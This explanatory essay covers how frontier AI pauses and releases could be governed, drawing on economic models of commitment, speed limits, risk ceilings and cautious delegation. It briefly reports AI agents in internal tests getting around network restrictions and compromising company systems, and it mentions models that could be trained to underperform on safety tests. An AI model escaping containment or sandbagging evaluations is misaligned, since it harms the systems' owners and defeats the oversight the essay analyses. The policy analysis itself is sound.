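# Institutions for deciding when to pause or release frontier AI

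## The decision to pause or release, and why promises about it are hard to keep

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, called developers here, train these systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the developers in China. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems. The same systems can find and exploit software flaws, may help someone make a biological weapon, and sometimes act against the wishes of the people running them, so at various points somebody has to decide whether to continue. A pause is a decision to stop a system's training, internal use or release for a time. Release means making the system available outside the company that built it.

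It is easy to promise a pause before the system exists. Once the system works and is worth billions, even an honest person who has learned nothing new may see less reason to keep the promise. Economists described this kind of problem in the 1970s. Many countries reformed their central banks from the early 1990s based on that work, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). One of the main proposals about AI copies those reforms.

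### Training, internal use, release, recall

A developer can halt a training run and resume it later, though it loses time and its computers sit idle. Training is therefore the easiest stage to stop without regret, provided nothing has gone wrong yet, but things can go wrong quite early. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a separate company. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July.

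Internal use begins when the developer's own staff use the model, often for AI research such as writing code, running experiments and helping to build the next model. The company can stop this use quickly, but it can't undo what the model has already found out, and any successor the model helped to train stays trained. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are also a file that people can steal or leak, and nobody can retrieve the copies once they circulate. *Why We Should Regulate AI Before Deployment*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which spread without Meta intending it.

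How far a developer can undo a release depends on its form. If customers use the model on the developer's computers, the developer can recall it quickly. Anthropic received a US government directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot disable the copies people have downloaded. Even a quick recall does not undo a break-in that has already happened.

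Public debate focuses on release, probably because release is the part the public sees. But a government that holds back a release does not stop training or internal use. When people called such a hold a pause in June 2026, Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, objected that it would widen the gap between what the public can use and what the companies have in-house. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, after those about which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

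A regulator can take a middle course between releasing a model and refusing it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox (a closed test setting), then use the trial's results to choose between release and withdrawal. This is sensible so long as the trial itself does no lasting harm, but a test environment may not contain a model. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face were in one at the time.

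### What "who decides?" leaves out

People who ask who should decide whether to pause or release a frontier AI system are usually asking several questions at once. They are asking who knows what the system can do, who has the authority to stop it, whether that party cares more or less about catastrophe than the public does, and whether it can bind itself to do later what it announces now.

The June directive shows that these do not always go together. The Commerce Department, which issued it, had the authority to do so, or acted as though it did. Anthropic had most of the information, having spent weeks testing the models' safeguards with outside experts and the government. By the company's own account, which is that of an interested party, officials offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around those safeguards. The two sides also weighed the same finding differently, since Anthropic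 did not think it justified recalling such a widely used product. The government had also not bound itself. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), inviting developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Commerce then used an older export law, so strictly speaking nobody broke a promise, but a developer who had read the order as an assurance would have been badly wrong.

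Fixing one of these does little for the others. An inspector with full access to a model can still lack any power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators are in roughly this position today. A body with both full access and full power may still want to release the model. The last item, the ability to bind oneself, is the least intuitive, and most of the economics concerns it.

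### Time inconsistency

A plan is time inconsistent if it is the best plan today but will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses are built, protecting them with dams and levees is worth the cost. The government announces that it will build no dams. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist. So they build, and the government then builds the dams. Society ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though the government acted reasonably at every step.

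Promises can be hard to keep even when nobody is greedy or stupid. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this finding was. People expect trouble from a despot or from a society whose members have conflicting goals, but Kydland and Prescott found it in a society of identical households. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* draws the practical lesson that the public may come to treat such promises as cheap talk.

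The mathematics is short. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies in two periods, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what people do in each, and $S$ the welfare of society. What people do first depends on the policy they expect later, so $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and then $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A government that waits until the second period takes $x_1$ as settled and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

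$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

A government that can fix $\pi_2$ in advance has one more term to count on the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

This term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, in this case the houses that people never build. The two governments make the same choice only if the term is zero, which happens if expectations do not affect behaviour or if the behaviour does not affect welfare.

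Kydland and Prescott wrote about dams, patents, taxes and inflation, but their argument can also be applied to AI. The houses correspond to a model trained without costly safety work, and the dams to permission to release it anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model brings society benefits of 100, of which the developer keeps 30. Safety work costs the developer 10 and cuts the expected harm from 60 to 5. Society then gets 100 − 5 − 10 = 85 from a model made with the work, 100 − 60 = 40 from one made without it, and 0 if the model is refused. A regulator who wants what is best for society will threaten to refuse any model made without the work. But once such a model exists, the regulator will allow its release, because 40 is better than 0. The developer expects this, so it skips the work and keeps 30 instead of 20. If it were sure the regulator would refuse, it would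 do the work, because it would otherwise get 0.

If the expected harm from the unsafe model were 120, refusing to release it would be the best choice when the time came, and the threat to refuse would be credible without further support. The temptation to release therefore arises only with models that are dangerous but still look worth having. A pause can also remove the temptation. If the developer can do the skipped work late, for the same 10, then sending the model back yields 85 minus the loss from delay, which is better than releasing it now unless that loss exceeds 45. The promise is therefore fragile where safety work is hard to add afterwards (filtering the training environments, for example) or where delay causes very large losses.

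It is also unclear whether developers respond to the threat at all, since they have other reasons to be careful. Winter and Bullock grant in *Radical Optionality* that companies have strong incentives to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations and provoke regulators, although they think competition works against those incentives. If the incentives were enough, the extra term in the equation would be close to zero and there would be no need to bind anyone. They seem unlikely to be enough for harms that fall mostly on outsiders, but how much safety work depends on developers expecting a refusal is an empirical question that the flood-plain argument cannot settle.

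### When a promise breaks for some other reason

The most innocent reason for breaking a promise to hold a model back is new information. If better tests show that the danger was small, society should want the developer to release the model. Kydland and Prescott remark in a note that uncertainty is not their central issue, since one can always write the plan as a set of responses to whatever turns up. A developer that promises to hold a model back unless it passes certain tests can release it after good results without breaking the promise. But the developer may still break the promise if the model fails the tests and would be very profitable.

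Short-sightedness is a separate problem. An executive who thinks only of this quarter's revenue will break promises about next year, and longer terms of office or more patient owners might help. Those remedies wouldn't help in the flood plain example, because Kydland and Prescott's policymaker already considers the entire future at every date. The policymaker still builds the dams because people have already decided to build houses there.

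Fear of a rival can also lead a company to break a promise to pause. In September 2026 the heads of the largest developers said publicly that the pace of improvement was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues reason that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A company that breaks its promise for this reason hasn't given in to temptation, and forcing it to keep its word might even do harm if the company that overtakes it is more careless.

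One way to tell these apart is to imagine a patient decision-maker with no competitors and the same information it had when it made the promise. If it would still break the promise, the problem is time inconsistency. Real cases will usually have more than one cause, and a developer under pressure has a strong incentive to blame new information or a rival when it is tempted to break its promise.

### Rules, discretion and delegation

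The standard remedy is commitment, an arrangement that makes it impossible or disadvantageous to depart from the plan later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, such as a penalty for breaking one's word, from "hard" ones, which remove the option, as when an army burns its boats so that it cannot retreat. A device may also be conditional, binding only if a certain event occurs or another party acts. In the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a strong safety standard can benefit both the companies that build general-purpose AI and those that adapt it for particular uses, because it applies to both and works as a commitment device. In the same model, a weak standard that applies only to the companies adapting the AI can reduce safety.

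A decision-maker with discretion takes each case as it arises and does what looks best. A rule fixes the response beforehand. Delegation gives the right to decide to another party, with or without limits on what it may choose. These categories overlap somewhat, because a delegate normally has discretion of its own and somebody has to apply a rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a rule that requires extra safeguards once a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Someone must still judge what counts as a substantial chance.

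Supporters of fixed rules want the triggering condition and its consequence written down in advance, as in Carnegie's example, so that nobody reopens the question once a model is finished. Supporters of delegation want an independent institution that weighs catastrophe more heavily than society does, much as governments hand interest rates to central bankers who dislike inflation more than voters do. Supporters of discretion want governments or developers to keep the decision. Some, like Winter and Bullock, want governments to build expertise and legal powers now and decide how to use them when the evidence is clearer.

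As of December 2026, only the developer of a frontier model can clearly stop it at every stage in the United States. The federal government can in practice stop a release or force a recall, but its legal authority to do so is not firmly established. The Commerce Department's June directive on Anthropic's models relied on an interpretation of export controls that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls novel, and the department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Also in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that such steps amount to a licensing regime without a statute or published criteria. Neither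 the directive nor the request restricted training, and the directive affected internal use only by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from access. Three proposals in Congress would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models, but none is law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

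## The case for fixed rules: thresholds, risk ceilings and speed limits

The simplest way to keep officials from giving in to temptation is to give them no discretion. In the invented example above, the regulator's threat to refuse a model built without safety work fails because the regulator can change its mind once the model exists. If refusal were automatic by law and no official could grant an exception, the developer would do the safety work and no model would have to be refused.

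A written rule has practical advantages too. Developers can plan around it, outsiders can check whether the government followed it, and there is little point in lobbying an official who has no choice to make. Companies can still lobby the legislature to repeal the rule, so how firmly it binds depends on how hard it is to change. Supporters therefore need a rule that is simple enough to apply without much judgement, and preferably one that a government will still want to keep once it feels the drawbacks.

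### If-then thresholds and the trading halt

Many proposals set if-then thresholds like Carnegie's. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research. In response, the institute proposes specifying in advance how much automation is likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to reallocate their resources once they pass that point. The same proposal appears in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Developers have also written their own thresholds and since revised them.

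American stock exchanges have had a fixed rule for halting trading since 1988, so nobody at an exchange has to decide whether a panic is justified. The current version, described in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, stops trading on every US exchange for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, the markets close for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent threshold stops trading.

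The rule stopped trading four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 9 March the index's fall reached 7 percent at 9:34:13 a.m., and the auctions to restart trading began at 9:49:13, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021). A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended. That conclusion is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exchanges were judging their own rule and "as intended" mostly means that trading stopped and restarted on time. On three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Still, the episode shows that a rule can repeatedly stop an activity within seconds, even when a great deal of money is at stake.

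AI lacks some of the conditions that make trading halts possible. The share index is public and no single trader controls it, whereas a developer runs many of the tests on its own models and could train a model to underperform on them. A pause in AI might also last months and leave out foreign rivals, while a trading halt lasts 15 minutes and covers everybody.

A known trigger can also change behaviour before anyone reaches it. MIT Sloan describes a "magnet effect" in a model of trading halts, in which prices become more volatile as the market nears the threshold, making a halt increasingly likely. A developer near a capability threshold might similarly rush to finish a training run before the rule applies. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to prefer rules that tighten gradually.

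### A speed limit that a regulator would want to keep

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. They prove that, under their assumptions, a regulator can keep to the cap without binding itself. If that result applies to AI, it removes much of the problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

In their model, people learn about a technology by doing and by waiting. Doing teaches them because a larger AI model or a wider deployment reveals effects that a smaller one does not, and waiting teaches them because some side effects take time to appear. Learning by doing is risky because the company can't scale the technology back down, while waiting is safe but delays the benefits. The two can interact, since a side effect might become visible only when the technology is large and enough time has passed.

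The technology is either good or bad, and society's gain or loss grows with the scale at which it is used. The company agrees about which outcome is good but is more willing to gamble. If society's payoff is $v$, the company's is $g(v)$, where $g$ is an increasing convex function with $g(0) = 0$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the next step up is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and that society gains 10 if the technology is good and loses 12 if it is bad. Society expects to lose 1. A company that keeps all of the gain but bears only 30 percent of the harm expects $5 - 1.8 = 3.2$, so it wants to go ahead.

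At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level of the technology it would choose if it ran the company itself with only the information it has as regulator. The company may go up to that level without charge but may not exceed it. The cap is adaptive, meaning it changes as the regulator learns more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other scheme of taxes or limits gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company may know and however keen it is to gamble. One half of the argument is short. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case the regulator can't do better than to steer the technology itself, so no scheme can guarantee more than that. The other half is to show that the cap always does at least as well. A company that goes right up to the cap does exactly what the regulator would have done. A company that stops short must have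 a reason, such as a bad test result, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that any reason good enough for the company is good enough for society. If $V$ is society's expected payoff and $U$ the company's, then for a lower and a higher level at the same date

$$V_{\text{low}} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{high}}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{g'(0)}\Big(U_{\text{low}} - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{high}}]\Big),$$

where $g'(0)$, the slope of $g$ just above zero, is positive. Whenever the company prefers the lower level, the right-hand side is positive, so society prefers it too. Working backwards from the final period extends this to a company that holds back now to keep its options open.

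This approach uses the company's private information without requiring the regulator to extract it. A company that privately learns its system is riskier than expected can be more cautious than the rule requires, but it can't exceed the limit because it believes the system is safer.

A regulator may be tempted to change its own rule because the company behaves strategically to influence what the regulator does next, because the regulator has learned enough about the company to see that part of the rule is pointless, or because it has lost interest in enforcing the rule once the technology has grown. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. Their second theorem shows that when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit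 is the only rule that is time consistent and also gives the best worst-case guarantee.

The cap stays worth enforcing because at each date it forbids only what the regulator would not do itself, given what it knows by then. Lifting the cap would help if the company privately knew that the technology was safe, but would do harm if the company knew nothing extra and was merely eager to continue. The regulator can't tell which is true, so no change it could make would be better in every case. More elaborate rules don't stay worth enforcing in this way. For example, if a scheme charged the company more for stopping early than for continuing to the cap, the regulator would later want to equalize those charges, because the company would then sometimes stop sooner and society would gain.

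If a rule should change only when the alternative is "better across the board", keeping the rule is fairly easy to justify. A regulator with definite opinions about the company might still be tempted to lift the cap. It might reason that a company pushing hard against the cap has probably seen good test results, and so expect to gain by lifting it, even though it could be wrong.

A larger limitation is that the company in this model chooses only how fast to scale, not whether to do safety work. Kydland and Prescott's government wants to make people behave better by threatening something it won't later want to carry out. A speed limit involves no such threat, which is partly why it is credible. But a regulator that used only a speed limit would still face the developer in the invented example who skips the safety work and expects to get away with it. Koh and Sanguanmoo do extend the model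 so that a bad technology may become a good one over time, for instance because safety research or new laws catch up with it. However, the chance of this depends on the date and the scale of the technology, not on the company's effort.

The result also depends on the regulator being able to observe the level of the technology and stop the company from exceeding it. The regulator can know little about the danger, and much less than the company, but it can't cap a level it can't observe. These conditions are plausible if the level means the amount of computing hardware used in a training run, but much less so if it means capability. The model also has only one company, so no rival can overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

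### Four rules for pacing developers

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is more specific in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which gives example numbers for four rules. The group would start with the first and simplest rule and move towards the fourth, using only one of the two in between. "Compute" here means the specialised chips on which developers train and run their models.

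| Option | Example of the rule | What an inspector has to observe | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute goes to serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How the company uses its compute and what it publishes | Most of the extra time comes early, when the danger is lower |
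| Lag | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the company uses for AI research | Someone has to define AI research and the end of training |
| Risk cap | Each company may incur at most about 1 percent existential risk a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Companies will press the assessors for low numbers |

The requirement to publish safety research is cleverly designed. An inspector can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much work is both. If a company has to publish everything it does with that quarter of its compute, it pays for any capability research it does there but shares the benefit with its competitors. The group would start with a floor of about 5 percent and raise it if the published work proved useful.

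The AI Futures Project regards the risk cap as the best of the four in principle, because it targets the danger directly. A company could satisfy it by using a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved, and would have to slow down only when doing so helped. But fixed rules are meant to take judgement out of the decision, and the risk cap barely counts as one because it depends on the judgement of assessors. A hostile government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are cruder but harder to abuse, because they apply to every company equally and an inspector who ignores a violation is easier to catch.

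The AI Futures Project gives an example of a risk ceiling that allows a one in a hundred chance per month of humans permanently losing control. This is very permissive by the standards of other industries. As the project points out, American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A government that caps risk will also care how long the cap delays its developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, therefore asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a deadline, meaning that each level of capability arrives at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that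 none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent.

Gan separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in operation, and it builds up for every month that the model runs. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the developer gains and not on how long this takes. If $F$ is the capability of the best model, $\dot F$ the speed at which it rises and $S$ the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard is

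$$\lambda = \big[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\big]\,e^{-S},$$

where $h$ is state hazard and $k$ is step hazard per unit of capability. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion.

Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if safety research uses the extra time, because a slower developer takes the same steps but spends more months operating each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, the compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

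The scenario runs from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which is 5.8 halvings.

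With all compute going to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months (the figures are rounded). This is longer than the 12 months of delay that the deadline allows, but the developer can also learn during development, which gives it $18 + 12 = 30$ months. If safety research is $a$ times as productive as Gan assumes, the developer needs at least $17.2/a$ months. At half the assumed productivity, it needs at least 34.4 months, so it cannot keep both promises under any rule. The break-even value of $a$ is $17.2/30$, or about 0.57.

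A regulator can therefore promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline only if it can rule out the possibility that safety research is very unproductive. This holds whatever numbers one puts in, because if productivity might be close to zero, meeting any ceiling that requires safety knowledge might take longer than any deadline allows.

Productivity above 0.57 of the assumed value is necessary but not sufficient, since a developer that spends all its compute on safety research never builds the final model. Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The developer puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows the full-speed development schedule a year late. Compute quadruples in that year, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. It is unknown whether any policy works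 between 0.57 and 0.69.

At 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed with the productivity Gan assumes. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They would notice the loss more than that figure suggests, because they get nothing for the first 30 months. The figure is small only because services are much more valuable afterwards. Better evidence about safety research would reduce this loss. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the assumed level could have the developer learn for 7.5 months, in which case customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, again with an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. If the full-speed period is 36 months instead of 18, customers lose 43 percent under the policy that gives them nothing at first.

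Gan says plainly that all these figures rest on judgements rather than measurements. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example", along with a guess that a good risk cap would reduce it to 40 percent. Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be for a 12-month pause to achieve that reduction, and uses the result as the assumed productivity. The 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of this assumed productivity, which nobody has measured. Other forecasters put the risk far lower, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower full-speed risk would not change the two fractions, because Gan lowers the ceiling along with it. But they do depend on knowledge about early models remaining useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy requires safety research to be slightly more productive than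 assumed.

A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed. Gan's policy does much better only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. If research is weak, a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling can remain near it for so long that total risk rises. With research at a quarter of the assumed productivity, this adds 20 percentage points to total risk and takes 52 months of delay. A limit on cumulative risk would avoid that problem, though the same arithmetic about deadlines would apply.

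Gan assumes that the regulator commits to its rule and that the developer obeys, so the analysis covers whether a promise can be kept but not whether it will be. The two questions are connected because rules that fix shares of compute have known dates but uncertain risk, while a risk ceiling has known risk but uncertain dates. If a government adopts a ceiling expecting a year's delay and ends up 25 months behind schedule, which is how long the same slowdown takes at half the assumed productivity, it will be under great pressure to abandon the ceiling. Compute floors would at least have caused only the delay the government expected.

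### When a weak standard backfires

A rule's effect also depends on where it sets its minimum and whom it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models the developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it. Each can pay to make the product safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

The model's simplest example sets every cost and revenue parameter to 1. If the companies split revenue equally, it works out as follows.

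| Minimum safety standard | Safety the developer provides | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than the 0.50 it would have reached without regulation. The developer knows the specialist will bring the product up to 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then does all the safety work for almost no profit. For any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak standard has this effect.

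When higher standards cover both companies, the product is twice as safe and both companies earn more. They can't reach this outcome by agreement, because once the developer has provided 0.50, the specialist earns the most by stopping at 0.75. The specialist then earns 0.31 instead of 0.25, and the developer is left with 0.13. The developer expects this, so it never provides the 0.50. This is the flood-plain problem between two companies. An enforceable standard solves it here by preventing the specialist from going back on the agreement after the developer has provided its share. This may also help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

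The example is limited as evidence about catastrophes. In the model, safety helps sell the product, so companies already want some of it, and nobody outside the market is harmed. But the lesson about weak rules also applies to pausing. A threshold slightly below what careful developers already do can become everyone's target, and a rule that applies only at release may encourage a developer to leave the safety work to somebody else.

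### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed rules is that their authors cannot foresee every case. A rule about release would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they were still in training and testing. A rule can also take effect in circumstances its authors never considered. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 crossed the 7 percent threshold for a trading halt one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions on their main exchanges. Trading stopped anyway, but the damage was small because the halt lasted 15 minutes. A mistaken halt to a frontier training run would do far more damage, and a rule that missed a new kind of danger could do even more.

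Supporters can reply that a fixed rule need not contain fixed numbers. The exchanges recalculate their thresholds every day from the previous close. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap changes with what the regulator learns, and the AI Futures Project would adjust its compute floors as measured capabilities changed and relax its risk cap if China sped up. These adjustments don't reintroduce discretion as long as the formula is set in advance and its inputs are public. This reply works well for surprises about quantities, such as a model that improves faster than expected.

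A formula works less well for new kinds of surprises, because it responds only to what its authors thought to measure, and someone then has to rewrite the rule. After the trading halts of March 2020, a task force reviewed them and asked the Chicago Mercantile Exchange to consider moving a related limit on share-index futures from 5 to 7 percent. The change took effect that October, about seven months after the halts. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, so a review at that pace would come too late.

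Even when the formula anticipates a change, somebody has to supply the inputs. Unlike a share index, which anyone can look up, the danger of an AI system has to be estimated, and whoever makes the estimate will know which answer would let a valuable model go ahead.

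## The case for handing the decision to a deliberately cautious institution

Society can choose who judges how dangerous a model is. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that society can be better off appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker will resist the temptation to create inflation, and because people know this, they plan for low inflation and get it. For frontier AI, the same reasoning favours a cautious institution that weighs catastrophe more heavily than society does.

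The argument about money is set out mathematically, so readers can see how caution helps and when more of it does harm.

### How well-meaning policymakers create inflation

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, build on an example from Kydland and Prescott. When firms and workers agree on wages, they have to guess how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than they guessed, labour turns out cheaper than planned, firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. If $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected, unemployment is

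$$U = U^n - \alpha(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $U^n$ is the natural rate (unemployment when people guess correctly) and $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect.

Society dislikes inflation. It would also like unemployment to be at some target $kU^n$ below the natural rate, because taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work and leave more people unemployed than is efficient. Its cost in each period is

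$$Z = a(U - kU^n)^2 + b\pi^2, \qquad 0 < k < 1.$$

The policymaker wants to minimise exactly this cost, but has to take people's expectations as given. The best choice is then $\pi = \frac{a\alpha}{b}(U - kU^n)$. People can work this out too, so they expect the inflation that the policymaker will choose. There is no surprise, unemployment stays at the natural rate, and inflation is

$$\pi = \frac{a\alpha}{b}(1-k)U^n.$$

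Economists call this the inflation bias. Society suffers the inflation and gets no extra jobs in return.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$, $b$ and $\alpha$ are all 1, the natural rate of unemployment is 6 percent and the target is 4 percent. If everyone expects zero inflation, the policymaker does best by creating 1 percent. Unemployment falls to 5 percent and society's loss falls from 4 to 2. But if people expect 1 percent, the policymaker's best choice is 1.5 percent, and if they expect 1.5 percent, it is 1.75 percent. The policymaker's best choice matches what people expect only at 2 percent, where slightly more inflation would do as much harm as good. Unemployment is then back at 6 percent and society's loss is 8. If the policymaker had been unable to create inflation, the loss would have stayed at 4.

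Barro and Gordon compare advising such a policymaker to keep prices stable with advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs. Telling an AI regulator to be tougher would be equally useless if toughness will look like a mistake when the regulator has to decide. But the bias requires an underlying conflict. If $k$ were 1, the policymaker would have no reason to want lower unemployment than the market delivers, and inflation would be zero. With AI, the conflict is that a developer pays for safety work while other people bear most of the harm.

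The model is very simple, but the problem also appears in more detailed ones. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and colleagues, uses a standard modern model of the economy to show that society is much worse off with a central bank that cannot commit itself than with one that keeps to an inflation target.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

In the formula for the bias, inflation falls as $b$, the weight on inflation, rises. Society can't change its own preferences, but it can appoint someone who puts more weight on inflation. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) shows that this can make society better off by its own standards, even though the appointee pursues the wrong objective.

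The price is a worse response to shocks. Suppose that after people have agreed on wages, something unexpected, such as a jump in oil prices, raises unemployment by $\varepsilon$. The central banker sees this and can soften the blow with some inflation. Since society dislikes both evils equally in the example, it would want the banker to offset half of the shock. A banker who weighs inflation $w$ times as heavily as society does offsets only $1/(1+w)$ of it. On the other hand, average inflation falls from 2 percent to $2/w$. If the shocks average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, society's average cost is

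$$4 + \frac{4}{w^2} + \sigma^2\,\frac{1+w^2}{(1+w)^2}.$$

The 4 comes from the natural rate, which monetary policy can't change. The second term is the loss from the inflation bias, and the third is the loss from shocks. With $\sigma = 1$, the results are as follows.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Share of a shock offset | Society's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's preferences ($w = 1$) | 2% | 1/2 | 8.50 |
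| Banker with $w = 7$ | 0.29% | 1/8 | 4.86 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0% | 0 | 5.00 |
| Ideal binding rule | 0% | 1/2 | 4.50 |

The best weight satisfies

$$\frac{4}{w^3} = \sigma^2\,\frac{w-1}{(1+w)^3}.$$

The left-hand side is the gain from reducing the bias with a little more conservatism, and the right-hand side is the loss from a worse response to shocks. At $w = 1$ the loss is zero because the banker already responds to shocks exactly as society would like. A small change in that response does almost no harm, while a small cut in the bias is valuable, so some extra conservatism always helps. When $w$ is very large, hardly any bias remains but the response to shocks keeps getting worse, so at some point society should stop increasing $w$. Rogoff proves in general that the ideal weight is large but finite.

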